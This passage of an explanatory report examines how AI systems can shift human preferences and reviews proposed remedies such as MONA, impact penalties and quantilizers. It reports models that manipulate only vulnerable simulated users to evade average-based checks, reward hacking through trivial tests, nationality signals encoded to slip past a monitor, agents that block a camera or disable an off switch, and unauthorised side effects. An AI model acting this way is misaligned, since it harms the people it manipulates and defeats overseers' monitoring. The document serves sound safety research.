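When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models also learned to identify those users and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. A hypothetical example shows why training would favor this. If every user approves of honest replies 80% of the time, and manipulation wins approval 100% of the time from the vulnerable 2% but only 20% of the time from everyone else, then manipulating everyone lowers overall approval to 21.6%, while manipulating only the vulnerable users raises it to 80.4%. Training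 can find that 0.4-point gain, but a developer watching the average could miss it, and a check of 100 random conversations would include only about two with vulnerable users.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour with extra safety training, or by using another model to screen the training data, helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

In these experiments the system clearly benefited, and it was trained on the users' reactions. But a language model simulated every user, and it may be easier to fool than a person or may reveal its weaknesses more openly.

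A milder version of this problem occurred with real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained on 2 May that several changes had each looked beneficial but had combined badly. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide the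 launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the good results.

The published evidence shows that users' reactions to earlier replies were used in training and that the resulting model was more agreeable. This is a narrower claim than the one often made about the episode, that AI manipulated the public. OpenAI did not report whether anyone's beliefs or habits had changed, or whether users who had changed then gave better ratings. The episode does show that a major developer can strengthen a reward for pleasing people, run its usual checks, and notice the result only after release.

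Asking people to reflect before they answer only partly removes the pull towards flattery and outrage. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the Twitter posts in their study by whether users said they wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry. It also had fewer hostile posts, but almost entirely because attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Because there were only about twenty posts per person to choose from, the result may reflect the supply of civil posts as much as what people want.

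### When models learn from models

Training on AI-written text can distort a system even if no person changes. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models degrade when each generation trains on text written by the one before, an effect they called *model collapse*. Rare material disappears first, and later generations produce an increasingly narrow range of text. In one run, a passage about medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails by the ninth generation.

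Chance alone can start the loss. If 1% of texts mention a rare disease and the next model learns from a random sample of 100 texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. If none does, no later model can learn about the disease from its predecessor.

That experiment made headlines as a forecast for the whole industry, but its harshest version had each generation discard nearly all the original human text. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found much less damage when they kept a tenth of it. Later in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, the error after n generations of replacement is n times the error of the first generation. If each generation instead trains on everything so far, the error is at most this multiple of the first:

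1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

The sum never exceeds about 1.64, no matter how many generations follow. After 20 generations, the error is 20 times as large with replacement, but less than two-thirds larger with accumulation. Experiments with language and image models showed the same contrast.

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found, also in simplified models, that when human data is kept, even a small fixed share of synthetic text can stop larger datasets from bringing further improvement. The resulting error can be permanent even if it stays bounded.

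In model collapse, a system's output returns as its input, but the system has no incentive to cause this, because the model gets worse at describing the original data. Training on human data as a remedy assumes that those data stay independent of the models. If people adopt chatbots' words and judgements, new human text will carry some of these back into training. Text from before 2022 avoids that problem but becomes less useful each year as a record of how people live and what they know.

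### From small effects to a large influence

The feed experiments give no support for assuming that small effects simply add up over time. One week of fewer hostile posts warmed people's feelings by about two degrees, and if each week added as much, the total would exceed the 100-point scale within a year. Yet six months of altered feeds narrowed the gap between the parties by only 1.5 points, though the interventions and measures differed. Stray and colleagues think that their experiment probably ran long enough for people to settle into a new balance.

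There are equally good reasons to think such experiments understate a system's total effect. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, and only for scattered individuals. The participants' friends, and the politicians and journalists whose posts the participants read, still had the same incentives as before. If a platform ranked posts differently for everyone, people whose living depends on attention would start to write differently.

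A randomised trial cannot detect this kind of effect when it reaches both groups equally. If an algorithm makes politicians more aggressive, users with the algorithmic feed and users with the chronological feed will both encounter more aggressive politicians, and the difference between the groups will be zero. Milli and colleagues point out that their own chronological baseline has this flaw, because people choose whom to follow partly based on what the algorithm has shown them.

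A superintelligence's effects on people would be even harder to measure than those of current AI systems. If it advised most of a country's citizens and wrote much of what they read, researchers there would have no unaffected group to compare them with. Every trial run inside that country might find no effect, even if the effect were enormous.

None of these experiments varied a system's capability while keeping its task and audience the same, so they cannot test Trivedi and colleagues' prediction that more capable systems provoke sharper changes. The persuasion results make it plausible that more capable systems would have greater influence, but seven weeks of X's algorithm did not change party loyalty, and people may hold other commitments just as firmly. Changing an adult's party in one summer is, however, a different task from influencing people over decades, including children who grow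 up with a system's answers.

Researchers still need to measure whether a recommender performs better with users it has changed. They could randomly assign two groups to different recommenders for a year, then give both groups the same new one and compare how well it predicts their behavior and keeps them using it. Any lasting difference in its performance would come from how the first year changed the people. Platforms already have the data and users to run this test.

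## What should a system aim at if it can change what people want?

If a platform found that its recommender did better with users it had changed, the platform would still have to decide whether this was a fault. A system that aims to satisfy people can succeed by serving the wishes they already have, or by giving them wishes that are easier to serve. People may be sincerely pleased either way, so their satisfaction alone doesn't show which happened.

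An example with invented numbers shows how a system could raise a person's satisfaction by changing what she wants. Suppose an assistant plans the days of a retired teacher, who spends most of them with friends. If it leaves her habits alone, her satisfaction is 5 each month. If it instead draws her into long conversations with itself until she prefers these to seeing her friends, her satisfaction is 2 in the first month, while she still misses her friends, and 9 in each later month, judged by her changed preferences. Judged by her original preferences, each later month would be only a 1.

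Over one month, leaving her alone scores higher, 5 to 2. Over two months, influencing her scores higher, 11 to 10, if each month is scored by how she feels at the time, but leaving her alone scores higher, 10 to 3, by her original preferences. Both margins grow over a year. Influencing her then leads by 101 to 60 when scored by her feelings at the time, and trails by 60 to 13 when scored by her original preferences.

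### A decision process with changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover such cases. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, consists of:

- a set of states of the world, s
- a set of states of mind, φ, which include any preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how the person rates events
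- a set of actions, a
- a rule P(s′, φ′ | s, φ, a) for the probability that an action leads to a given new state of the world and new state of mind
- a reward function R_φ(s, a, s′) for each φ, which rates a step as the person would in that state of mind

In an ordinary Markov decision process, there is only one reward function. Here, the teacher might rate the same month 1 or 9, depending on φ. The process is *normatively ambiguous* unless one policy is best under every reward function she could come to have. If it is ambiguous, someone has to choose which of her ratings count.

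The paper defines influence by comparison with an *inaction policy*, under which the system always does nothing. The way a person's preferences would develop under that policy is their *natural reward evolution*. A policy influences the person if it makes their preferences more or less likely to develop in any other way, even as a side effect.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximise. To apply them all to the teacher, suppose she would keep her original preferences if left alone. Suppose also that her changed preferences rate every month of the assistant's company at 9, including the first, and every month with her friends at 4. Over two months, the notions give these scores:

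| Notion | Whose ratings count | Leave alone | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers at the time, month by month | 10 | 11 |
| Myopic | Hers now, for the current month only | 5 | 2 |
| Final | Hers at the end, for every month | 10 | 18 |
| Initial | Hers at the start, for every month | 10 | 3 |
| Privileged | One set that the designers choose | 10 or 8 | 3 or 18 |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had by then without the system | 10 | 3 |
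| Constrained real-time | Hers at the time, with influence ruled out | 10 | Not allowed |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | 10 and 8 | 3 and 18 |

The real-time score is the sum of the reward R_φ(s, a, s′) over all steps, where φ is the person's preferences at each step. The initial score uses her preferences at the start for every step, and the final score uses her preferences at the end. ParetoUD rejects influence in this case because it scores lower than inaction under her original preferences.

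### Ratings at the time or in hindsight

The real-time notion resembles what recommenders maximise when developers train them by reinforcement learning on clicks. In one of the paper's examples, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. At first he rates exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10, but once converted he rates exposure at 100. Over three steps, converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone earns 30.

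Adding these numbers assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob. The paper gives an example where this assumption leads to a bad result. A person's original self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and their changed self rates them at 25 and 20, so both selves prefer inaction by five points. Over three steps, the best real-time policy is to influence the person twice and then stop, which scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, against 15 for never influencing them. The system acts against the preference both selves share because the changed self rates both options higher.

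Bob could protect himself by rating exposure as much worse the longer the system will run. But converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and the two could keep escalating forever.

Final reward relies on hindsight, which is often wiser, as when people come to value schooling they resisted. But it also lets the system shape the preferences it will be judged by. In the teacher's case, influence would score higher even over a single month, 9 to 5. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to training language models on people's ratings, since people rate a reply after it has affected them.

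Under the myopic notion, the system leaves the teacher alone at first, but if she has already changed, it keeps her as she is, by 9 to 4. It can also favour clickbait, which gets a click immediately but makes the reader distrust the service later. A system that considers only the current step is also less useful for tasks that need planning.

### A fixed standard

Initial reward seems to remove the motive for influence, because changing someone's later wishes can't change the standard the system is judged by, but it can hold people to wishes they would have outgrown. If a therapy chatbot learns what a patient wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may encourage those patterns even if he would soon have questioned them. If the teacher had already changed when her assistant first learned her preferences, it would try to keep her that way, and to draw her away again if she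 returned to her friends. Relearning her preferences every year might not help, because she would state the same ones again.

A system that aims at a fixed standard can also push people away from that standard. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition talks him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates every step at −10.

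The terms of a fixed standard can also stop fitting the world. For example, the word "ministry" would no longer fit after the health ministry had merged with the system's own offices. The teacher's original preferences may include no rating for a companion that has known her for thirty years. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that retraining on new preference data doesn't solve this, because people express their new preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong, since people revise their concepts as they meet new cases, although they may learn the new concepts from the system.

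With privileged reward, the designers choose the standard, such as what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Carroll and colleagues have no objection if the chosen standard leads to good behaviour. But they offer no general way to find such a standard, and Derek's case shows that serving one set of preferences can still turn a person against those preferences.

### The course a person would have taken

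The natural-shifts notion rates each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system. This allows for growth, so Charlie's chatbot would stop encouraging his old patterns of thought at about the time he would have abandoned them anyway, but it would not help him abandon them sooner. The notion also works badly for Derek. He would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the system still pushes him into poetry.

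Constrained real-time reward goes further by requiring people's preferences to develop exactly as they would if the system did nothing. This protects Bob, Derek and the teacher, but it would also stop a tutor from giving a pupil a love of mathematics. In most of the paper's examples, it allows the system only to do nothing. A superintelligence that cured a common disease would change what people hope for from old age, so the rule, taken literally, would forbid the cure.

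Both notions depend on knowing what would have happened without the system, and someone has to choose what "without" means. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. A developer could instead choose a blank page, a chronological feed or a rival's product, and each would give a different natural course.

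After forty years of a superintelligence, no unaffected group would be left for comparison. Even a perfect estimate of the preferences people would have had without it would describe opinions about housing, work or medicine under conditions that no longer existed. The natural course of people's preferences also isn't necessarily good, since it can include a deepening addiction or prejudices that children pick up from their parents.

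### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence under two conditions. The first, "unambiguous desirability" (the "UD" in the name), is that every set of preferences the person could come to have must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. The second is that no other policy meeting the first condition may be better by one set of preferences without being worse by another. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every set of preferences Taylor could come to have ranks staying undecided last. The system may therefore encourage either career, and the rule doesn't determine which.

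Such agreement may be rare. In Bob's case, the rule allows only inaction, because each of his selves objects to what the other wants. The rule also forbids more as the system becomes more powerful, because every self the system could produce has a veto, including those it could produce only by manipulation. For example, if a superintelligence could persuade a patient to despise medicine, it could offer a treatment only if the patient would still approve after being persuaded.

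The paper concludes that each of the eight notions either tends to cause unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

### How far ahead should the system plan?

Developers could keep one of these notions and adjust the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the system maximises its score. Carroll and colleagues find that a longer horizon can strengthen or weaken an incentive to influence people. It makes slow kinds of influence possible and gives the system time to make up for an early loss, as with the teacher from the second month on. But later harms then also count towards the score. YouTube explored longer horizons partly because clickbait damaged users' trust.

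They prove a result for a simple class of cases, with two sets of preferences, no chance events and no way back after the change. If the person's long-run average rating can be higher after the change than without it, influence scores higher under the real-time notion once the horizon is long enough. Low early ratings affect only how long the horizon must be. If the teacher rated the first month at −100 instead of 2, influence would still come out ahead at 28 months, with a total of 143 against 140. A system that serves people for decades would have time to make up for much larger early losses.

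A short horizon doesn't solve the problem, since clickbait is rewarded within one step. The horizon may not even be short in practice. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, always the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If developers keep retraining it on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it comes to choose as though it had planned the whole session.

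### An impossibility, or eight failures?

Carroll and colleagues give small examples, with numbers they chose, in which each of eight notions goes wrong. The examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. They also don't prove that the problem is impossible to solve, because a ninth notion might succeed. An impossibility theorem would list conditions that any acceptable notion must meet and show that no notion can meet them all.

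One of the paper's arguments applies beyond the eight objectives. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has energy, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. The paper gives her case the same numbers as Bob's, so the two are mathematically identical. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but an objective that depends only on states, actions and ratings has to treat the two cases alike.

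An obvious reply is that the description omits the difference, perhaps that Bob comes to believe falsehoods and Diana doesn't. The paper accepts that its argument relies partly on such omissions, but doubts that designers could record everything relevant. It also proves that an ordinary Markov decision process whose states include the history can express any way of scoring whole histories that people settle on. The mathematics could therefore represent the right answer if someone supplied one.

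The eight notions also leave out people's preferences about changes in their own preferences, which seem central. The notions' reward functions score events in the world but not the change from one state of mind to another. Derek can rate life as a poet, but he has no direct way to rate becoming someone who hates poetry. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) had already called for research on people's preferences about their own preferences and how these change, and it distinguished permissible change from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues name this gap as a limitation, so a notion that filled it would be a serious candidate for a ninth.

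The evidence therefore counts against any rule that works from ratings alone, but it doesn't suggest that acceptable behaviour is impossible. Carroll and colleagues point out that people help each other without a theory of changing selves. This is less reassuring when the helper is a superintelligence, because a friend's influence is limited by the friend's abilities and by what other friends say.

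### Consent

Refusing to change anyone is not a neutral default. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A system could try to tell the two apart by asking people before it changes them. The teacher could refuse to trade her friends for the assistant, and Diana could agree in advance to be nudged on days when she won't want it.

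Asking for a person's consent doesn't settle whether their earlier or later wishes should count. In the paper's opening example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. The assistant must either override what she wants now or make her earlier request pointless.

Small changes that a person consents to can also add up to a large one he would have refused at the start. Suppose someone's politics lie on a scale from 0 to 100, and he will agree to any persuasion that moves him up to 5 points from where he stands. He could go from 0 to 100 in twenty steps and agree to each one, although at the start he would have refused to go past 5. Whether his original views should still count after the twentieth step is a moral question, and we can't settle it by checking that he consented to each step.

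Aiming at what people would want if they were well informed solves only part of the problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that people sometimes change their values on purpose, for instance by practising an art form to appreciate it better. It argues that serving informed preferences avoids the harder question of how to help someone whose informed preferences change. A superintelligence would also often supply the information, so it could influence what those preferences are.

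A system also has to recognise when people change their minds. People may answer the same moral question differently a month later because their views have changed or because they answer inconsistently. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) recommends data on the same people over time, which can reveal whether and how their preferences change. Such data would not show whether the system caused the change.

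### Endorsement on reflection

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses the DR-MDP and treats influence on preferences as unavoidable. Its proposed system tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, and is limited in how it may change that person. One limit is *reflective endorsement*, which requires that the person, looking back at the end of the period, not be too dissatisfied with what happened.

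Alone, this has the same weakness as final reward, since the changed teacher would look back with pleasure. Kanwal and Tran add other limits. The system must not increase factual errors that shape people's preferences, and it must not create lasting conflict between their short-term wants and their deeper values. When it is unsure what people want, it should keep their options open. The limit on factual errors distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's if the conspiracy theories are false and the trainer is honest. It would not protect the teacher if her assistant never told her anything untrue.

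They also propose an influence budget. At each step, the system measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under its own policy and under a baseline policy. One cap limits this distance at each step, and another limits the total over all steps.

The formulas have three problems that need fixing. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap at each step to limit the speed of change, but it limits how far the person is from the baseline, so it allows a sudden jump up to the cap as well as a ten-year drift to the same point. The formula also compares averages, so a policy that was equally likely to make someone a fervent supporter of either of two opposing parties could count as having no influence. Comparing whole distributions, as Carroll and colleagues do, would fix this. Finally, the total counts a lasting change again at every step. With monthly steps, a lasting shift of one unit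 adds 120 units to the total over ten years, so a fixed budget eventually rules out even a small lasting benefit.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that choosing a baseline and deciding how large a budget is acceptable involve moral judgement. Better formulas would not settle these choices. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison in education, and that a baseline of no intervention is wrong where a person is already on a course that includes addiction or violence.

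The timing of these choices also matters. If a country voted on the budget after living with a superintelligence for thirty years, the system would already have helped shape how much influence the voters found acceptable. An earlier vote would avoid this, but the voters would be setting limits for a way of life that none of them had experienced.

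## What could limit the shift or its harm?

An influence budget would limit how far a superintelligence changes people's preferences, but not how far it changes hospitals, laws or technology. Broader remedies could reduce what a system gains by causing change, limit the size or pace of the change, or train the system to handle new conditions better.

### Short-sighted training with human foresight

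The scoring repairs for oracles try to remove a forecaster's gain from influencing events. An agent that acts over many steps has a similar gain, because ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a method that removes this credit but still lets an agent follow long plans. The agent learns to maximise, for each action separately:

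immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer, which might be a person, a panel or a model of human judgement, makes the estimate without seeing the action's results.

Suppose the health service's system proposes to stop paying for the ministry's own statisticians. If the cut makes later plans easier to pass, ordinary training on fifteen years of results would reinforce the proposal. The short-sighted method would reinforce it only if the overseer expects the cut to be good for the health service.

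The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three tests, giving both the same feedback at each step. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem, and then a program that had to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial test cases, then poor programs that passed them. With short-sighted training, it scored lower on the measured reward, but its programs did better on high-quality tests it had not seen. (The researchers had told the model to program badly, so that training had something to improve.)

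In another test, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions followed the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's score fell sharply. The model with short-sighted training did not use nationality and scored roughly as well as possible without it.

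The remaining test was a grid world where a camera ended the game once it detected a box going into a hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward twice. The fully short-sighted agent pushed in only one box, as intended.

The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan test, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model made the final decision. The hidden signals returned, because the copy also responded to the tone of the text. Keeping results out of approval would be hard in a health service that runs for decades, because overseers remember which plans went well and approve more plans like them. If the years after each cut to the ministry's staff were calm, the overseers might come to favour such cuts.

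The method also does not prevent harm within a single step, such as misleading the overseer about the current proposal. Developers have to choose steps small enough that none could have an unacceptable effect on its own, which may be very restrictive for a superintelligence. The method also makes a system less useful, because an overseer may reject good actions that look like mistakes. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. *MONA*, from January 2025, recommends the method for future systems, not those of its time.

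Even if the method worked perfectly, it would remove only one reason for the system to change the world. For example, overseers would still approve a cure for a common disease because it would help patients, and the system would then have to work in the world the cure produced.

### Leaving chosen effects out of the score

Some developers may want a system to plan far ahead in most matters but gain nothing by influencing certain things, such as people's political views. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it deliberately. Their method scores an action as though the delicate part, Z, had developed as it would under some default action:

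score of action a = average of U(a, Z under the default action)

U is the total reward. The action still gets credit for effects that reach the reward in other ways, but none for effects that pass through Z.

In one illustration, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent would first have to push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. The path-specific agent scores its options as though the person stayed where they were, so it treats the short path as blocked and takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path.

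This lets the agent adapt to changes it did not seek, but gives it no reason to pull the person out. A system that ignored the ministry's independence in the same way would gain nothing by weakening or rebuilding the ministry. Krueger and colleagues think it is often better to have no incentive to change people's preferences than to have an incentive to preserve them, because good arguments and evidence should be able to change people's minds.

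Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in Krueger's simulated news service. They treated readers' interests as delicate but let the recommender gain readers by serving them well. Interests drifted more slowly than before, at little cost in accuracy, but they still drifted, as they did even under random recommendations. (Krueger's context swapping slowed the drift at first and ended up with more of it.)

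The method therefore protects only things that are *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that people's political preferences may be fairly stable, because they already withstand competing attempts to influence them. The health ministry was not stable, since it declined without anyone trying to weaken it.

The designers also have to know how the delicate part would have developed under the default action. They generally can't learn this from experiments alone when effects unfold over several steps, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. For a superintelligence, they would have to simulate a society that never adopted its proposals. They would also have to keep the delicate part small enough for the system to remain useful, since even persuading people to accept a vaccine means changing what they think.

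### Penalties for impact

A designer can discourage accidental change by making all change costly. An *impact penalty* subtracts a measure of change from the reward:

score = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d is the distance between the current world and a baseline, and β is the weight given to that distance. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that both the distance measure and the baseline can create bad incentives.

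One simple measure asks only whether the agent could still return to the baseline. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so after one irreversible act the agent has no reason to avoid others. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which averages the loss of options:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

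R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. If ten states were reachable in the baseline and breaking a vase makes four of them permanently unreachable, the penalty is 0.4, ignoring how long it takes to reach each state. Breaking a second vase increases the penalty.

The baseline matters just as much. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing things. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer, and agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt so nobody could eat it.

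The baseline could instead be the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. This ended the interference but led to *offsetting*. An agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have smashed it. After collecting the reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt because the vase was broken in the baseline. A medical system with this baseline could gain by curing patients and then letting them die of something else.

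A *stepwise* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is then penalised for each change only once, when it makes the change. To catch delayed damage, the calculation also compares how the actual and hypothetical worlds would develop if the agent did nothing from then on. With this baseline and relative reachability combined, the agent avoided the bad behaviour in each of the three main test worlds.

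But doing nothing is a poor baseline once others depend on the agent. A self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, and the crash would spill its passenger's coffee, so the car would not be penalized for spilling the coffee while driving. Similarly, if a health service had come to rely on a superintelligence, many kinds of harm would follow if the system did nothing, so it would not be penalized for causing those same harms. A penalty based on the stepwise baseline could also fail to count the ministry's decline. If a statistician retires and the ministry leaves the post empty because the system has been reliable for years, a day of inaction by the system would hardly have changed that decision.

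### A large penalty stops useful work

*Attainable utility preservation* measures impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), the penalty is:

λ × average over the other goals i of |Q_i(action) − Q_i(doing nothing)|

Q_i is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for goal i after that choice, and λ has the same role as β. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as well as losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that this helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. Krakovna and colleagues found a related effect in a world with an off switch. With the never-acted baseline, agents penalised only for lost options disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any difference left it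 alone. The researchers also note that penalising every difference gets in the way of desirable change.

Turner and colleagues tested their penalty in SafeLife, a game on a large grid of living and dead cells. The score ignored certain green patterns, which stood for things people value but forgot to mention. The researchers used a single other goal, which a neural network had generated from random exploration. In a task where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent with the penalty earned 111% as much reward as an agent without it and caused 39% as many side effects. In another task, the penalty removed only a quarter of the side effects. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

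A superintelligence's most useful acts would have some of the largest impacts. Suppose a cure is worth 100 units of reward and has an impact of 50, while closing the ministry's statistics office saves time worth 10 and has an impact of 5. An impact penalty with a weight below 2 allows both acts, and a higher weight forbids both. To allow only the cure, designers would have to mark its effects as intended or give the statistics office extra weight, so they would need to know in advance which changes matter.

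Current models often cause side effects, even in small tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. When a request was ambiguous, such as a request to forward an email when two matched the description, the models acted without asking 38.8% of the time, although they had been instructed to ask. Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when records depended on one another or related records were in different tools, as is normal in a health service.

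That study measured side effects but did not test a penalty for them in training. *RLVP* (2026) penalized steps that broke explicit rules during training, such as a requirement to read a record before changing it. In simple administration and customer-service tasks, violations fell to nearly zero and success stayed high. On a harder benchmark, harmful actions fell about sixfold, though the small model in that test rarely completed the task with or without the penalty. Explicit rules avoid the problem of choosing a baseline, but they cover only harms that somebody thought to write down.

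### Choosing a good plan instead of the best

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how hard a system searches. It starts from a familiar range of actions, such as plans that competent officials would propose, and picks one at random from the top-scoring fraction, such as the top 1%. That plan is less likely to have a misleading score than the single highest-scoring plan.

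Picking at random from the top-scoring fraction of plans that officials might make limits the risk. If one such plan in 10,000 is a disaster that happens to score well, at most one in a hundred of the top 1% is a disaster. A system that always took the highest-scoring plan might choose a disaster every time. But the risk accumulates with use. At one chance in a hundred per plan, a system that adopts 100 plans a year has a 63% chance of at least one disaster in that time. Picking from the top 10% lowers this to about 10%, but the plans are then closer to what officials would have done anyway.

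Krakovna and colleagues point out that quantilizing helps to prevent side effects but does not measure them. It also relies on familiar plans being safe, which is less certain after the system has changed the conditions those plans were made for. If officials learn to plan from the system's own briefings, the system will have influenced the plans it picks from. A quantilizer also won't find a plan that cures a disease if no official would ever have proposed it.

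### Slowing down enough to retrain

Developers could accept large changes but limit their pace, so that retraining keeps up. As a toy example in invented units, suppose a system moves the world by v units a month, and its dispositions still work until the world has moved 6 units from the one it was trained for. Retraining it with proper checks takes 3 months, so v has to stay below 2 to keep the world from moving 6 units in that time. If v starts at 0.5 and doubles every 4 months, it reaches 1 at month 4 and the limit of 2 at month 8.

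| Assumption | Limit on v | Month in which v reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 | 8 |
| Retraining takes half as long | 4 | 12 |
| Training leaves twice the margin | 4 | 12 |
| v doubles every 8 months instead of 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Each version fits the world as it was when its retraining began | 1 | 4 |

Doubling the margin or the speed of retraining gains only four months, because the pace of change soon doubles again. The last row is probably the most realistic. A version trained on January's data is used from April to July, so it must handle six months of change instead of three.

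Nobody knows how to measure v or the margin. A regulator could instead count concrete things, such as the hospitals the system runs or the ministry's reviews that still use independent data. Changes from other causes would use up the margin too.

Somebody would also have to enforce the limit. The developer can see most of what its system does, but loses customers by slowing it down. A government could require a new licence for each expansion, but it would need its own way to measure the change, and its limit would not bind other countries.

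Retraining also needs a standard of good behaviour. Earlier versions of the system become poor standards as conditions change, and corrections like DAgger's need experts who can judge what the system has built. A health service could preserve such experts by paying a group of statisticians to work without the system, or by leaving one region outside it. Patients there would go without the system's benefits, and new medicines and ideas from outside would still affect the region somewhat.

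The government could also test whether the ministry's officials still catch bad plans before approving them. Each year, it could slip ten seriously flawed plans in among the real ones. If the number caught fell from eight to three, the government would have a warning well before officials stopped catching any. Tests of the AI system alone would miss this decline because it occurs among the officials around the system.

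### Practising on simulated futures

Before deploying a system, developers could train it on many invented futures. In some, the ministry might have merged with another department. In others, it might have lost its statisticians, so that its officials only repeated the system's analysis. Developers could then see whether the system had learned to get approval or to submit to an independent check, and reinforce the second. The invented futures don't need to be accurate predictions, but their designers do have to think of varying the reviewers' independence. Developers could also train the system to defer to people whenever a situation looks new, but this helps only while people can still judge the situation.

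A fixed set of futures leaves out how people respond to the system being tested. Trivedi and colleagues describe an evaluation as a pair (D, μ), where D is the range of interactions the system faces and μ turns its behaviour into a score. D stays the same whatever the system does in an ordinary evaluation, but in a *dynamic evaluation* it depends on the system's policy, because the simulated people, institutions and other AI systems keep adapting to the system.

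A dynamic test of the health service's system might begin with officials who check every plan, then check less as the system proves reliable. If the system responded by sending ever shorter summaries, the officials could no longer catch its errors by the end of the test, so the score would have to include their remaining skill. Trivedi and colleagues warn that measures of what people and an AI produce together can miss slow changes in what people learn. By such a measure, the ministry would look like a success even as its officials lost their skill.

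The paper sets several requirements for this kind of test. The simulated actors must adapt strategically, in the ways real people do. The designers must decide how many layers of "they expect that it expects" to include and which kind of settled outcome the score refers to. Scores must also be comparable between runs and between systems. According to the paper, no existing method meets all of these requirements. In tests for dangerous capabilities, the other parties usually follow a script. Some multi-agent testbeds come closer to meeting the requirements by letting a system interact with a population of agents.

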